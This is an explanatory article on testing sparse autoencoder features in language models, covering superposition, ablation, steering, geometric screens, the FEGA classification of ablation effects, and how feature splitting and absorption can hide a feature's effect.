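# Ablation, steering and geometric screens as tests of sparse autoencoder features

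## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and what a test of one must show

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those activations into parts people can interpret. It is one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network arrives at its outputs. For every token of text (a word or a piece of one), each layer of a language model produces a vector of numbers called the hidden state, written h. An SAE rewrites h as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is called a feature, or sometimes a latent or atom. Training uses only unlabelled hidden states, so the features come without names, and researchers must then work out which ones stand for something and which ones affect what the model does. They usually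 test a feature by removing it, adding it, or examining its weights, and these tests can give conflicting results for the same feature.

### Why a model might hold more concepts than dimensions

Neurons in large language models seem rarely to stand for just one concept each, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. Many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. The study attributes this to superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions.

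The argument assumes that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of hidden states, and the concept's strength as distance along that direction. A space of n dimensions can contain at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n, so a model that uses these can represent far more concepts than it has dimensions. Almost perpendicular directions can still overlap slightly, which causes interference, meaning that a reading along one direction also picks up a little of every other active concept whose direction overlaps with it. Sparsity limits this interference because most concepts are absent from most text, so few overlapping ones are active together. A nonlinear step can then remove the small false readings that remain.

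*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a long survey, gives an example that can be checked by hand. Three concepts are each assigned a direction in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another. If only the first concept is active, with strength t, the readings along the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. Setting the negative readings to zero recovers the strengths of all three concepts exactly, even though the plane has only two dimensions. But if all three concepts are active with equal strength, the vectors cancel and h is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this state from one in which no concept is active.

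Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn such arrangements in training. They gave a network five concepts of differing importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the concepts were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four, as antipodal pairs (two concepts at opposite ends of one line), and at 90 per cent it stored all five as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how far these findings generalise to real networks. The evidence from trained language models is more indirect. Shi and colleagues describe work by Gurnee and colleagues in which a sum of three neurons picks out one compound word almost perfectly, though each neuron also responds to unrelated phrases. That looks like superposition, but Gurnee and colleagues did not try to show that the model held more concepts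 than neurons. An SAE assumes that each concept is a single direction, but *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that some concepts may not be.

### How an SAE encodes and rebuilds a hidden state

If hidden states are sparse sums of overlapping directions, then a large enough sample of them should allow a learning algorithm to recover the directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early attempt to do this for language models. An SAE has an encoder, which turns h into a long list of feature activations z, and a decoder, which turns z back into an approximation of h, written ĥ:

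z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each row of the matrix W_enc holds one feature's encoder weights, and each column of W_dec is one feature's decoder direction d, usually of length one. The vectors b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets (biases). Training adjusts all of these to make ĥ close to h while keeping most entries of z at zero. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains that, for a fixed method and dictionary size, a sparser z generally makes ĥ a less accurate copy of h.

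The function σ determines which features fire, meaning they have an activation above zero. It acts on the pre-activation, the number that the encoder weights and bias give for a feature.

- With ReLU, a feature fires whenever its pre-activation is positive, and its activation equals that number.
- With TopK, which *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) brought to this use, only the k largest pre-activations on each token survive, so whether a feature fires depends partly on its competitors.
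- With JumpReLU, each feature has its own learned threshold; a pre-activation above the threshold passes through unchanged and anything below becomes zero.

This example of the arithmetic uses an invented SAE with three features and a hidden state of two numbers, h = (2.0, 0.5). For simplicity, each feature's encoder weights equal its decoder direction, every encoder bias is −0.2, the decoder bias is zero, and σ is ReLU.

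| Feature | Decoder direction d | Pre-activation | Activation z | Contribution to ĥ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8 | 1.8 | (1.8, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.3 | (0, 0.3) |
| 3 | (−0.6, −0.8) | −1.6 − 0.2 = −1.8 | 0 | (0, 0) |

The contributions add up to ĥ = (1.8, 0.3), so the reconstruction error is h − ĥ = (0.2, 0.2). Here the error comes entirely from the bias, which prevents weak, spurious activations but also lowers the activations of the features that do fire. JumpReLU was designed to avoid this tradeoff. With no bias and a threshold of 0.3, the activations would be 2.0, 0.5 and 0, and the reconstruction would be exact. TopK with k = 1 and the original biases would keep only feature 1 and leave an error of (0.2, 0.5).

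In real SAEs the error is substantial. Shi and colleagues cite dictionaries for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that explain at least 65 per cent of the variance of the hidden states, which leaves up to 35 per cent unexplained. The error is also partly systematic. The survey reports that Engels and colleagues predicted part of the error vector with a linear regression on h, with an average R² between 0.15 and 0.72 depending on the dictionary. It also reports that Marks and colleagues severely disrupted a small model's performance on a grammar task by deleting the error.

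A concept that the SAE failed to capture may sit in the error, where no test of a feature will detect it. Replacing the original hidden state h with the SAE's copy ĥ also changes the model's output, even when no feature has been altered. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares ĥ with and without the feature, and leaves h out of the comparison.

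### The two halves of a feature

Liu and Deng (2026) argue in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that a feature should be treated as a pair, its encoder weights and its decoder direction, though it is commonly identified with the decoder direction alone. The encoder weights determine from the hidden state whether the feature fires, and the decoder direction is what the feature adds to the reconstruction when it fires. Either part can be informative when the other is not.

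In the example, feature 2 can stop firing while its decoder direction stays correct. Lowering its encoder bias from −0.2 to −0.6 reduces its pre-activation to −0.1, so it no longer fires on this hidden state. Its decoder direction is still exactly (0, 1), so a researcher who knew the concept's true direction would still record a perfect match. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026), a single-author preprint on a toy model, centres its criticism of current practice on this distinction, treating a match of directions and firing when the concept is present as separate empirical claims. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) likewise uses two separate scores on artificial data with known answers, one for how closely the decoder directions match the true ones and one for whether features fire at the right times.

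### Four claims about a good feature

Suppose researchers have labelled an SAE feature "French text". Calling it a good feature can mean any of four things.

It may mean that the feature detects the concept, so that it fires on French text and not on other text. *Position* (2025), a paper that recommends SAEs for discovering unknown concepts, defines an interpretable feature as one whose values track the presence or absence of a single concept. A feature can fall short of this by firing on text that is not French or by missing some French text. We can learn little about the misses from a label based on the passages where the feature fires most strongly, because that sample excludes the passages where it does not fire.

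A second claim is that the model's output depends on the feature. Detection does not establish this, because a hidden state can contain information that later layers ignore, and an SAE trained to copy hidden states will copy that information too. Hoang and colleagues make the general point that only an intervention, not activation evidence alone, can establish a causal contribution.

A test can also check control, for example whether the model continues an English prompt in French when someone pushes up a feature for French. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which have an understandable effect on the text it produces. It also requires that the text stay coherent, since a strong enough push in almost any direction will change the output somehow. Control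 must also be repeatable. A feature for Paris might plausibly have a similar effect in questions about capitals and about tourism. A feature that helps copy a word from earlier in the prompt may matter just as much, but its effect on the output will depend on which word is there to copy. Hoang and colleagues call the first kind value-like and the second pointer-like.

The fourth and strongest claim is that the feature exists in the model and is not merely a convenient unit of one dictionary. Researchers choose the number of features before training. Shi and colleagues mention a dictionary of 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, of which roughly 12 million ever became active. They also report a caution from the release of Gemma Scope, a large open collection of SAEs, that 30 million dictionary entries would not establish 30 million features in the model. A dictionary may also split one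 concept among several features, or let a narrow feature absorb some of a broader one's cases. Real language models come with no known list of true features to check against. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) observe in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* that finding those features is the reason for training an SAE. Researchers therefore rely on proxies, or on toy models in which they planted the concepts themselves.

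Shi and colleagues grade evidence on a finer scale of six levels, from information that some decoder can read out of h to an account that predicts behaviour it was not fitted to. They place removal and steering together on the fifth level, as two ways to show that a feature has a causal role in the model. This grouping is reasonable for a survey of the whole field, but it hides a difference that matters for single features. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), which applies SAEs to a physics network, separates the two. Removal tests whether a later part of the network needs the feature, and writing tests whether the feature can steer that part.

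### Necessity, sufficiency and the three tests

The older terms for that difference are necessity and sufficiency. A feature is necessary for a behaviour if removing only that feature weakens or eliminates the behaviour. It is sufficient if adding it produces the behaviour where there was none. Neither property implies the other. In a room with two lamps, each lamp is sufficient for light but neither is necessary. A fuse is necessary but not sufficient, because it gives no light without a lamp. In neural networks, both properties are matters of degree and hold only for a given output and set of prompts.

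Makelov and colleagues also apply the terms "sufficient" and "necessary" to whole reconstructions. In their test task, the small language model GPT-2 Small has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". To test sufficiency, they replace activations with their SAE reconstructions and measure how much of the model's preference for the right name survives. To test necessity, they remove the reconstruction, keep only the average activation and the reconstruction error, and compare the damage with that from keeping only the average. Sufficient here means enough to maintain a behaviour, not necessarily enough to start it. Passing these tests supports the dictionary as a whole but does not validate any individual feature.

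Ablation means setting one feature's activation to zero, or to a reference average, and measuring how the model's output changes. Setting it to zero subtracts z times d from the hidden state. Ablation seems at first to test the second claim, dependence, and therefore necessity. It also depends on detection, because zeroing a feature changes nothing where the feature does not fire.

Steering adds a chosen multiple of a feature's decoder direction to the hidden state, or sets the feature's activation to a chosen value. Researchers then look for the concept in the model's output. Steering seems at first to test control, and therefore sufficiency. It can be applied even when the feature has not fired. In the worked example, feature 3 is inactive, so zeroing it changes nothing, but adding twice its direction moves h from (2.0, 0.5) to (0.8, −1.1).

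A geometric screen computes a number from directions in the SAE's weights, such as the cosine similarity between a decoder direction and a reference direction for the concept. It requires no intervention on the model, so researchers can apply it to every feature in a dictionary with little compute. It appears to address the fourth claim, existence in the model, but only as well as the reference direction represents what the model uses. Liu and Deng also use weights, but they compare a feature's encoder weights with the model's input vocabulary and its decoder direction with the output vocabulary. From this they predict which tokens activate the feature and which tokens it promotes, and they use ablation to check the predictions about output.

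## Ablation: removing a feature and measuring what changes

Ablation has no strength to tune, because the feature's own activation fixes how much to remove. Li (2026) chose it for this reason in a study of image models, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. Researchers still have to choose what value to put in the feature's place, which tokens to edit, how many features to remove together and how to measure the change in the output. These choices can shrink a large effect or eliminate it.

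### One ablation from start to finish

An SAE feature fires on the last token of the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", and a researcher wants to know whether it contributes to the model's answer, "Paris". Ablation tests this in five steps.

1. Run the model on the prompt. Save the hidden state h at the SAE's layer, and save the model's output, which is a list of logits. A logit is the raw score that the model gives to one possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities.
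2. Encode h with the SAE and read off the feature's activation z.
3. Subtract z times the decoder direction d from h.
4. Run the remaining layers on the edited hidden state.
5. Compare the new logits with the saved ones.

Suppose that z is 4 and that the layers after the SAE do little more than convert the hidden state into logits. Suppose each unit of d adds 0.3 to the logit of "Paris" and nothing to any other logit. Removing the feature then lowers the logit of "Paris" by 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities equals e raised to the difference between their logits, so the odds of "Paris" against each other token fall by a factor of e^1.2, or about 3.3. If "Paris" was ten times as likely as "London" before, it is about three times as likely afterwards.

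Real features seldom affect only one token. If each unit of d also adds 0.1 to the logit of "London", the ablation lowers that logit by 0.4, and the odds of "Paris" against "London" fall by a factor of only e^0.8, about 2.2. At an earlier layer, multiplication no longer gives the effect, because attention and other nonlinear steps process the edited hidden state before it reaches the output. The researcher then has to run step 4 to measure the effect, or approximate it from the model's gradient.

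### What to put in the feature's place

Step 3 amounts to setting the feature's activation to zero. For most parts of a network, zero has no special meaning. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it an arbitrary value, with no reason to expect it to be neutral, and repeats its main experiments with mean-ablation as a check. Zero is easier to justify for SAE features, because a feature's activation is usually zero when its concept is absent.

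A usual value can still be out of place in a particular prompt. If other features for Paris and for landmarks stay active, the later layers receive a combination that ordinary text might never produce. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish deletion, the loss of information about the input, from spoofing, the insertion of false information. Spoofing makes the later layers respond as they would to a different input, or produces a state unlike anything in training. To separate the two kinds of damage, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage. Any damage beyond that minimum must come from spoofing, since every constant deletes the same information.

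They tried this on the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small, using the Mary-and-John naming task. For the median component, the minimum damage was only 11 per cent of the damage from zero-ablation and 33 per cent of the damage from mean-ablation. On these figures, most of the damage from zero-ablation came from the choice of zero as the replacement value. Zero may be a much more unusual value for these components than for a sparse feature, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for SAEs, but the same problem could arise there.

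Mean-ablation replaces the activation with r, its average over some reference text. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, write the edit as (r − z) times d. If r is 1 in the Paris example, the ablation removes three units instead of four, the logit falls by 0.9, and the odds fall by a factor of about 2.5. On a token where the feature does not fire, the same formula adds one unit of d. Mean-ablation can therefore add some of the concept to text that lacked it, which is a drawback when the test is meant to measure the effect of removing the concept.

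The choice of reference text also affects the result. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads, explains that zero-ablation removes both a component's average output and its deviation from that average, while mean-ablation removes only the deviation. If the reference text consists entirely of prompts about Paris landmarks, and the feature's activation is close to 4 on all of them, then r is also close to 4. The edit then changes almost nothing, and the researcher finds no effect even if every answer depends on the feature. In the preliminary trials of *Thinking Sparks!*, mean-ablation often separated the groups of heads only weakly.

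The argument for using the mean instead of zero is stronger when replacing a whole hidden state than when subtracting one feature, which is usually a far smaller edit. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) scores an entire dictionary by comparing the original model, the model running on SAE reconstructions, and a baseline that replaces each hidden state with the batch mean. It avoids zeros because they push the network far outside its normal range and exaggerate the damage.

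A third option is to replace the feature's activation with its value on a different prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends this kind of swap because it allows more control. For example, an activation in the prompt "The Colosseum is in" may carry the language of the sentence, the identity of the landmark and the fact that the sentence concerns a location. Zeroing the activation disturbs the model if any of these matters. Replacing it with the value from "The Louvre is in" changes only the information about the landmark, because the prompts share the rest. The finding is therefore narrower, since the swap cannot detect the contribution of information that both prompts share.

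### Which tokens, and how many features

A language model's attention layers move information from earlier tokens to later ones, so a feature that fires several words earlier can influence the answer. Guo and colleagues therefore ablate a feature at every token but the first. They studied four combinations of model and SAE, using features that a statistical score had linked to one of eleven tasks. In GPT-2 and two Gemma 2 models, 28 to 33 per cent of the selected feature–task pairs involved a feature that never fired at the final token, even though removing it had a non-negligible effect, as estimated from the model's gradients. In Llama-3.1-8B, this was true of one pair out of 23. Ablating the features in these pairs only at the final token would have had no effect.

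Ablating a feature at every token shows only the combined effect across tokens. The feature may do one thing at the word "Eiffel" and another at the word "in". Ablating it at one token at a time can separate these effects, but it may miss a contribution that several tokens share.

Researchers can also remove a set of features, which often has a much larger effect than removing one. Hoang and colleagues tested this in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, on a task where the prompt assigns labels to groups of arbitrary words and the model must supply the right label. They kept only examples that the intact model answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100 per cent. Removing nine features of a TopK SAE at the final token reduced accuracy to 18.4 per cent. Removing nine other features, matched for how often and how strongly they fired, reduced it to an average of 93.6 per cent.

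Across four tasks and three SAEs, removing the chosen set always hurt performance more than removing the matched sets, but the size of the drop varied from 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points. These results show that the sets matter but, as Hoang and colleagues acknowledge, not that every feature in them is necessary. One feature might account for nearly all of the effect, or several might be able to replace one another, in which case removing any one alone would change little.

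### Keeping or discarding the reconstruction error

The procedure above edits the original hidden state, so it keeps the reconstruction error. A researcher can instead make the same edit to the SAE's reconstruction ĥ, comparing the model's output on ĥ with its output on ĥ minus z times d.

Feature 1 of the invented SAE from the earlier table shows the difference. If we keep the error, ablating the feature moves the hidden state from (2.0, 0.5) to (0.2, 0.5). If we start from the SAE's copy, ablation moves the state from (1.8, 0.3) to (0, 0.3). Both methods subtract (1.8, 0). Comparing the original h with the ablated copy would give a change of (2.0, 0.2), which wrongly attributes the SAE's error of (0.2, 0.2) to the feature.

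Later layers are nonlinear, so the same edit can still have different effects on the output when it is made from different starting points. Keeping the error is better for claims about the model as it normally runs, because the baseline is then the unaltered model. With a reconstruction baseline, the SAE has already changed the model and may have weakened the behaviour being studied. Hoang and colleagues kept the error when they removed sets of features and measured accuracy, but used the reconstruction baseline to analyse single features.

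### How to measure the change in the output

In the Paris example, the ablation lowered one logit by 1.2. The effect on the probability of "Paris" depends on its starting value. If only this logit changes, a probability of 50 per cent falls to 23 per cent and 90 per cent falls to 73 per cent, but 99.9 per cent falls only to 99.7 per cent. Heimersheim and Nanda show the same effect for increases, where adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. A researcher who ranks features by change in probability will therefore tend to overlook those that affect answers to which the model already assigns a probability near 100 per cent.

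Rank and accuracy are coarser still, because they don't change until one token overtakes another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) measured GPT-2 Small's preference for the right name over the wrong one in the same naming task. The average difference in logits was about 3.5, which makes the right name 33 times as likely. An ablation that cut the difference by 1.2 would leave the right name about 10 times as likely. The feature would have contributed about a third of the logit difference, but accuracy on an average example would not change. For this kind of reason, the study prefers the logit difference to a count of flipped answers. Accuracy is useful when the practical question is whether the model still performs the task.

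Unlike all these measures, a divergence such as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence doesn't need a target token. It compares the model's whole probability distribution before and after the edit and gives a single number, which is zero if nothing has changed. It can detect effects that nobody thought to look for. But it has no sign and cannot distinguish a feature that supports "Paris" from one that suppresses it or one that affects punctuation. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which tested models of up to 6 billion parameters, found that such choices of metric and method can lead to different conclusions about how a model works.

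An example from Guo and colleagues shows why the sign of the effect and the choice of readout both matter. Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating one feature raised this to 0.403, so the feature had been lowering the probability. Ablating another, which removed a vector four times as long, barely changed it. Neither ablation altered the model's top-ranked answer, so accuracy would not have changed in either case. Guo and colleagues picked the example after their main analysis, as an illustration, but it is enough to show that the size of the removed vector is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

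### What a positive result establishes

If the output changes, it causally depended on this feature's contribution in the contexts tested and under the baseline used. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that such results apply only to the tested distribution of prompts. *Thinking Sparks!* likewise treats a large effect from its zero-ablations only as evidence of necessity under complete removal.

The result does not establish that the feature's label is correct. Suppose the feature in the Eiffel Tower example is labeled "Paris" but responds to any famous landmark. Removing it could still lower the logit of "Paris", because the later layers may use the information that the prompt names a landmark. Every prompt about the Eiffel Tower would give the same misleading confirmation. To tell which label is right, the researcher needs prompts for which the two labels predict different activations, such as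 one about the Colosseum, which should activate a landmark feature but not a Paris feature.

Part of an ablation's effect may also come from other concepts whose directions overlap with that of the removed feature. In the invented SAE, removing feature 1 raises the reading along feature 3's direction from −1.6 to −0.52, even though feature 3 was inactive and was not ablated. A later layer that reads along that direction will respond to the change.

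### What an average over prompts hides

Researchers usually ablate a feature on many prompts and report the average effect on the right answer. This average can be large even when the feature has no fixed effect on the vocabulary. Suppose a feature helps the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt, and removing it lowers the logit of the right word by 1.2 in each of 50 prompts, each with a different right word. The average drop for the right answer is 1.2, but if the ablation leaves the other logits unchanged, the average drop for any one of the 50 words is only 0.024.

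Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA), which Hoang and colleagues introduced in a preprint in July 2026, is a method for detecting such cases. It removes one feature in up to 64 prompts where the feature fires and records the change in every logit. The changes for each prompt form a vector, which FEGA scales to length one so that only the direction of the effect counts. It then classifies the shape of the cloud formed by the vectors for all prompts. FEGA requires at least eight prompts with a measurable effect, and it sets a feature aside if more than 30 per cent of the prompts show practically none.

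FEGA then checks five descriptions, from most to least specific, and assigns the first that fits. The main conditions are listed below.

1. Directed ray: the average cosine similarity between pairs of effects is at least 0.80. Removing the feature pushes the logits the same way almost every time.
2. Axis: a single line accounts for at least 80 per cent of the cloud, measured by squared length, but at least 15 per cent of the prompts lie on each side. The feature moves the logits along one line, in opposite directions on different prompts.
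3. Mixture: the effects form two to four clusters, each with at least a tenth of the cloud's weight and an internal similarity of at least 0.70, and the clusters reappear when the analysis uses only some of the prompts.
4. Low-dimensional span: two, three, four or eight directions together account for at least 90 per cent of the cloud.
5. Low-dimensional residual: at least 10 per cent of the cloud remains after subtracting the average direction, and two to four directions account for at least 80 per cent of that remainder.

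The rules must be separate and applied in order because a low similarity score is ambiguous. Suppose the effects on six of eight prompts point exactly one way and the effects on the other two point exactly the opposite way. Of the 28 pairs, 16 have a similarity of 1 and 12 have a similarity of −1, so the average is 0.14. This is far below the threshold for a ray, but every effect lies on the same line, so the effects meet the rule for an axis.

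If no description fits, FEGA looks for weaker patterns. It labels a cloud unresolved when there is evidence that the effects are spread over many directions, and undefined when there isn't enough evidence even for that. Neither label means that the feature has no effect. FEGA separately flags features whose effects vary greatly in size, since a feature could push the logits in a steady direction but be a thousand times stronger in one prompt than in another.

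### Stored facts and copying operations in Gemma-2-2B

Hoang and colleagues applied FEGA to hidden states after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B to compare value-like features, here tied to stored facts, with pointer-like features, here tied to operations such as copying. They used a ReLU SAE, a TopK SAE and a Matryoshka Batch TopK SAE, each with about 65,000 features. The Matryoshka SAE learns nested dictionaries of increasing size and limits the total number of active features across a batch of tokens.

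The pointer-like candidates came from four tasks. The model had to continue a repeated sequence of arbitrary words, give the label that the prompt had assigned to a group of words, complete a rule about invented categories, or translate a word after seeing some examples. Hoang and colleagues treat translation as a mixed case because it also draws on vocabulary learned in training. For each task they built 50,000 prompts from 1,000 templates or sets of examples, which they call families. They selected features that fired at the final token in at least 90 per cent of all prompts and also reached that rate within at least 90 per cent of the families. This gave between 4 and 78 features for each combination of task and SAE.

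The value-like candidates came from the RAVEL benchmark, which has prompts such as "The city of Paris is located in the country of". A search procedure looked for the smallest group of features that could transfer the country of one city to another without changing attributes such as language and continent. It selected 12,900 features in the ReLU SAE, 2,828 in the TopK SAE and 3,654 in the Matryoshka SAE. FEGA had too little evidence to classify between 40 and 59 per cent of these. The table gives the outcomes for the rest, as percentages calculated from the published counts.

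| Outcome | Pointer-like, all SAEs (239) | Value-like, ReLU (7,715) | Value-like, TopK (1,167) | Value-like, Matryoshka (1,750) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed ray | 1.3% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Axis or mixture | 0% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Low-dimensional structure | 1.3% | 14.0% | 36.3% | 30.3% |
| Unresolved, many directions | 31.0% | 24.1% | 23.7% | 25.8% |
| Undefined | 66.5% | 61.7% | 37.8% | 43.4% |

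The row for low-dimensional structure combines spans, residuals and a few looser one-dimensional cases. The 239 pointer-like entries include a feature once for each task it was selected for.

Removing a feature rarely has a single fixed effect. Only 25 of the 10,632 classifiable value-like features form a directed ray, as do three of the 239 pointer-like entries. The decoder direction is fixed by construction, so the variation must arise in the layers between the SAE and the output. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a feature for France might raise the logits of rival countries in one prompt and shift the expected language in another.

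The variation follows a simple, low-dimensional pattern for 14 to 36 per cent of value-like features, depending on the SAE, compared with about 1 per cent of pointer-like features. Hoang and colleagues explain the difference by noting that the right answer in a copying task changes from prompt to prompt.

That explanation is plausible, but the way the features were selected may have produced part of the contrast. A pointer-like candidate had to fire in nearly all prompts of a task, across many different right answers, so a feature that promotes one word could hardly qualify. The search for value-like features had no such requirement, so it could include a feature that fires only for cities in one country, where the right answer is always the same. The groups may also differ in how often their features fire. Comparing features matched for firing frequency and variety of right answers would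 be a fairer test.

The high share of undefined cases also warrants caution, because FEGA's percentages depend on thresholds that Hoang and colleagues describe as conventions. The similarity score gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so small changes spread over thousands of unlikely tokens can hide agreement about the few likely ones. All the results come from one layer of one small model, read at a single token and measured against the SAE's reconstruction. Hoang and colleagues propose repeating the analysis at successive layers, which could show where in the model an edit with a fixed direction starts to have many different effects.

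## Why removing a feature can show nothing

If removing a feature doesn't change the output, the model may not use the feature. But an ablation can also show no effect because the feature was inactive, because another feature or a later layer compensated for its removal, because the information had already moved to another token, or because the researcher measured the wrong part of the output. Each of these causes produces evidence that an irrelevant feature would not, so researchers can check for them before concluding that a feature does nothing.

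### Features that never fired

Zeroing an inactive feature leaves the hidden state unchanged, so if every logit stays exactly the same, that is a sign that the feature never fired. Removing a feature that does fire almost always shifts some logits slightly.

If a feature fires on only some of the prompts, averaging over all of them understates its effect where it does fire. Suppose it fires on 10 of 50 prompts about its concept, and removing it lowers the right answer's logit by 1.2 each time. The average drop over all 50 is only 0.24. Researchers can report the fraction of prompts on which the feature fires (here 20 per cent) alongside the average effect on those prompts.

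If a feature does not activate on examples of its concept, it has failed to detect the concept, but the model may or may not use that concept. The encoder's threshold may be too high, or two concepts represented in opposite directions along the same line may cancel. In language models, the way an SAE divides concepts among its features can cause this failure in two other ways.

### Splitting and absorption

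Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary uses several features for a concept that a smaller one covers with a single feature. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE for Gemma-2-2B in which one feature fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". Ablating the lowercase feature at the word "Louise" has no effect, because the capital-letter feature fires there instead.

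To find such splits, Chanin and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the single most useful feature, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a feature raised the classifier's F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) by more than 0.03, they counted that feature as part of a split. In a typical split, the second feature raised the score by about 0.08 and each later one by less than 0.01. Once researchers know which features make up a split, they can remove them together.

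Absorption is harder to spot because the gaps in when a feature fires look arbitrary. Whenever the word "short" appears, the concept "starts with S" is present too. An SAE could fire one feature for each, or it could add the "starts with S" direction to the decoder direction of the "short" feature and leave the general feature silent on that word. Training favours the second solution because it needs fewer active features.

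Chanin and colleagues prove this for a simple case. Let p be the direction of the general concept and c the direction of the specific one, perpendicular and of length one, so that h = p + c when both are present. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption. The general feature has encoder weights p − δc and decoder direction p. The specific feature has encoder weights c and decoder direction c + δp. On h = p + c, their activations are 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

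(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c,

which is exact for every δ. The activations add up to 2 − δ, and a sparsity penalty on that sum keeps falling until δ reaches 1. At that point the general feature is silent whenever the specific concept is present, yet it still fires normally on h = p. The proof lets the specific feature's decoder direction grow longer than one. With its length fixed at one, the activation at full absorption would be √2, or about 1.41, which is still cheaper than 2.

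Small SAEs trained on artificial data behaved as the proof predicts. When the strength of the general concept varied slightly, absorption was only partial. The general feature's activation was 1.00 when its concept appeared alone and 0.22 when the specific concept was also present. Ablating the feature in the second case would remove only about a fifth as much activation, making the feature look nearly irrelevant.

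The "short" example comes from an SAE at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Feature 6510 fires on most words that start with S, but not on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires on it instead. Chanin and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept from the hidden state. The probe's weights gave them a reference direction for "starts with S". Feature 1085 had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with that direction, about a fifth of feature 6510's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the direction to the hidden state.

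They then asked the model for the first letter of "short" and ablated the features that fired on the word. They measured the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other letters. Ablating feature 1085 had an effect above 6 on this difference, and no other feature's effect came near 0.5. When they removed the probe's direction from feature 1085 and repeated the ablation, the large effect vanished. The model was therefore using the concept "starts with S" on this word, although ablating the feature that seems to represent that concept would have shown no effect.

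The same steps can distinguish absorption from irrelevance in other cases. If the main feature is inactive but a probe still detects the concept in the hidden state, the next step is to look for another active feature with a component along the probe's direction, then test whether removing that component changes the output.

### Information that has moved to another token

Chanin and colleagues turned this procedure into an absorption rate. They looked for words on which the probe identified the letter correctly but none of the main features for that letter activated. They counted such a word as absorption if one other feature had a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025 and an ablation effect at least 1.0 larger than the next feature's. The rate is the number of these absorption cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly. They found absorption in every SAE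 they tested, including some they trained for two other small models, and found more in wider and sparser SAEs.

The measure stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. The prompts contain a few solved examples and then end with text such as "dog has the first letter:". The model computes the letter at "dog" but gives its answer at the final token, and attention copies the letter there around layer 18. After that, removing a feature at "dog" hardly affects the answer, even if the feature still fires there and was essential a few layers earlier.

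If ablation has no effect because the information has already moved to another token, the result depends on where the researcher makes the edit, whereas ablating an irrelevant feature has no effect at any layer or token. To find where the information moves, Chanin and colleagues used activation patching, swapping hidden states between prompts at one layer and token at a time and recording which swaps changed the answer. Ablating the feature at every token of a late layer is a simpler check, but it works only if the SAE uses the same feature for the information after it moves. If a different feature fires at the final token, ablating the original one there removes nothing.

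### Measuring absorption without ablation

Chanin and colleagues gave three drawbacks of using ablation to measure absorption: the model must be able to do the task reliably and answer in one token, the method fails in late layers, and it is slow. They proposed a projection version, which measures how much of the probe's direction each feature contributes. With p now standing for the probe's direction, the share contributed by one feature is

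z (d · p) / (h · p).

Suppose the hidden state has a projection of 4 along p, and a feature whose cosine similarity with p is 0.12 fires with an activation of 20. The feature contributes 2.4 of the 4, or 60 per cent. If that share exceeds a chosen threshold while the main feature does not fire, the case counts as absorption. This projection version of the test works at any layer and needs no task. It can also count cases where several features absorb a concept together or the main feature fires weakly, which the ablation version excludes. But it cannot show whether any later layer uses the contribution.

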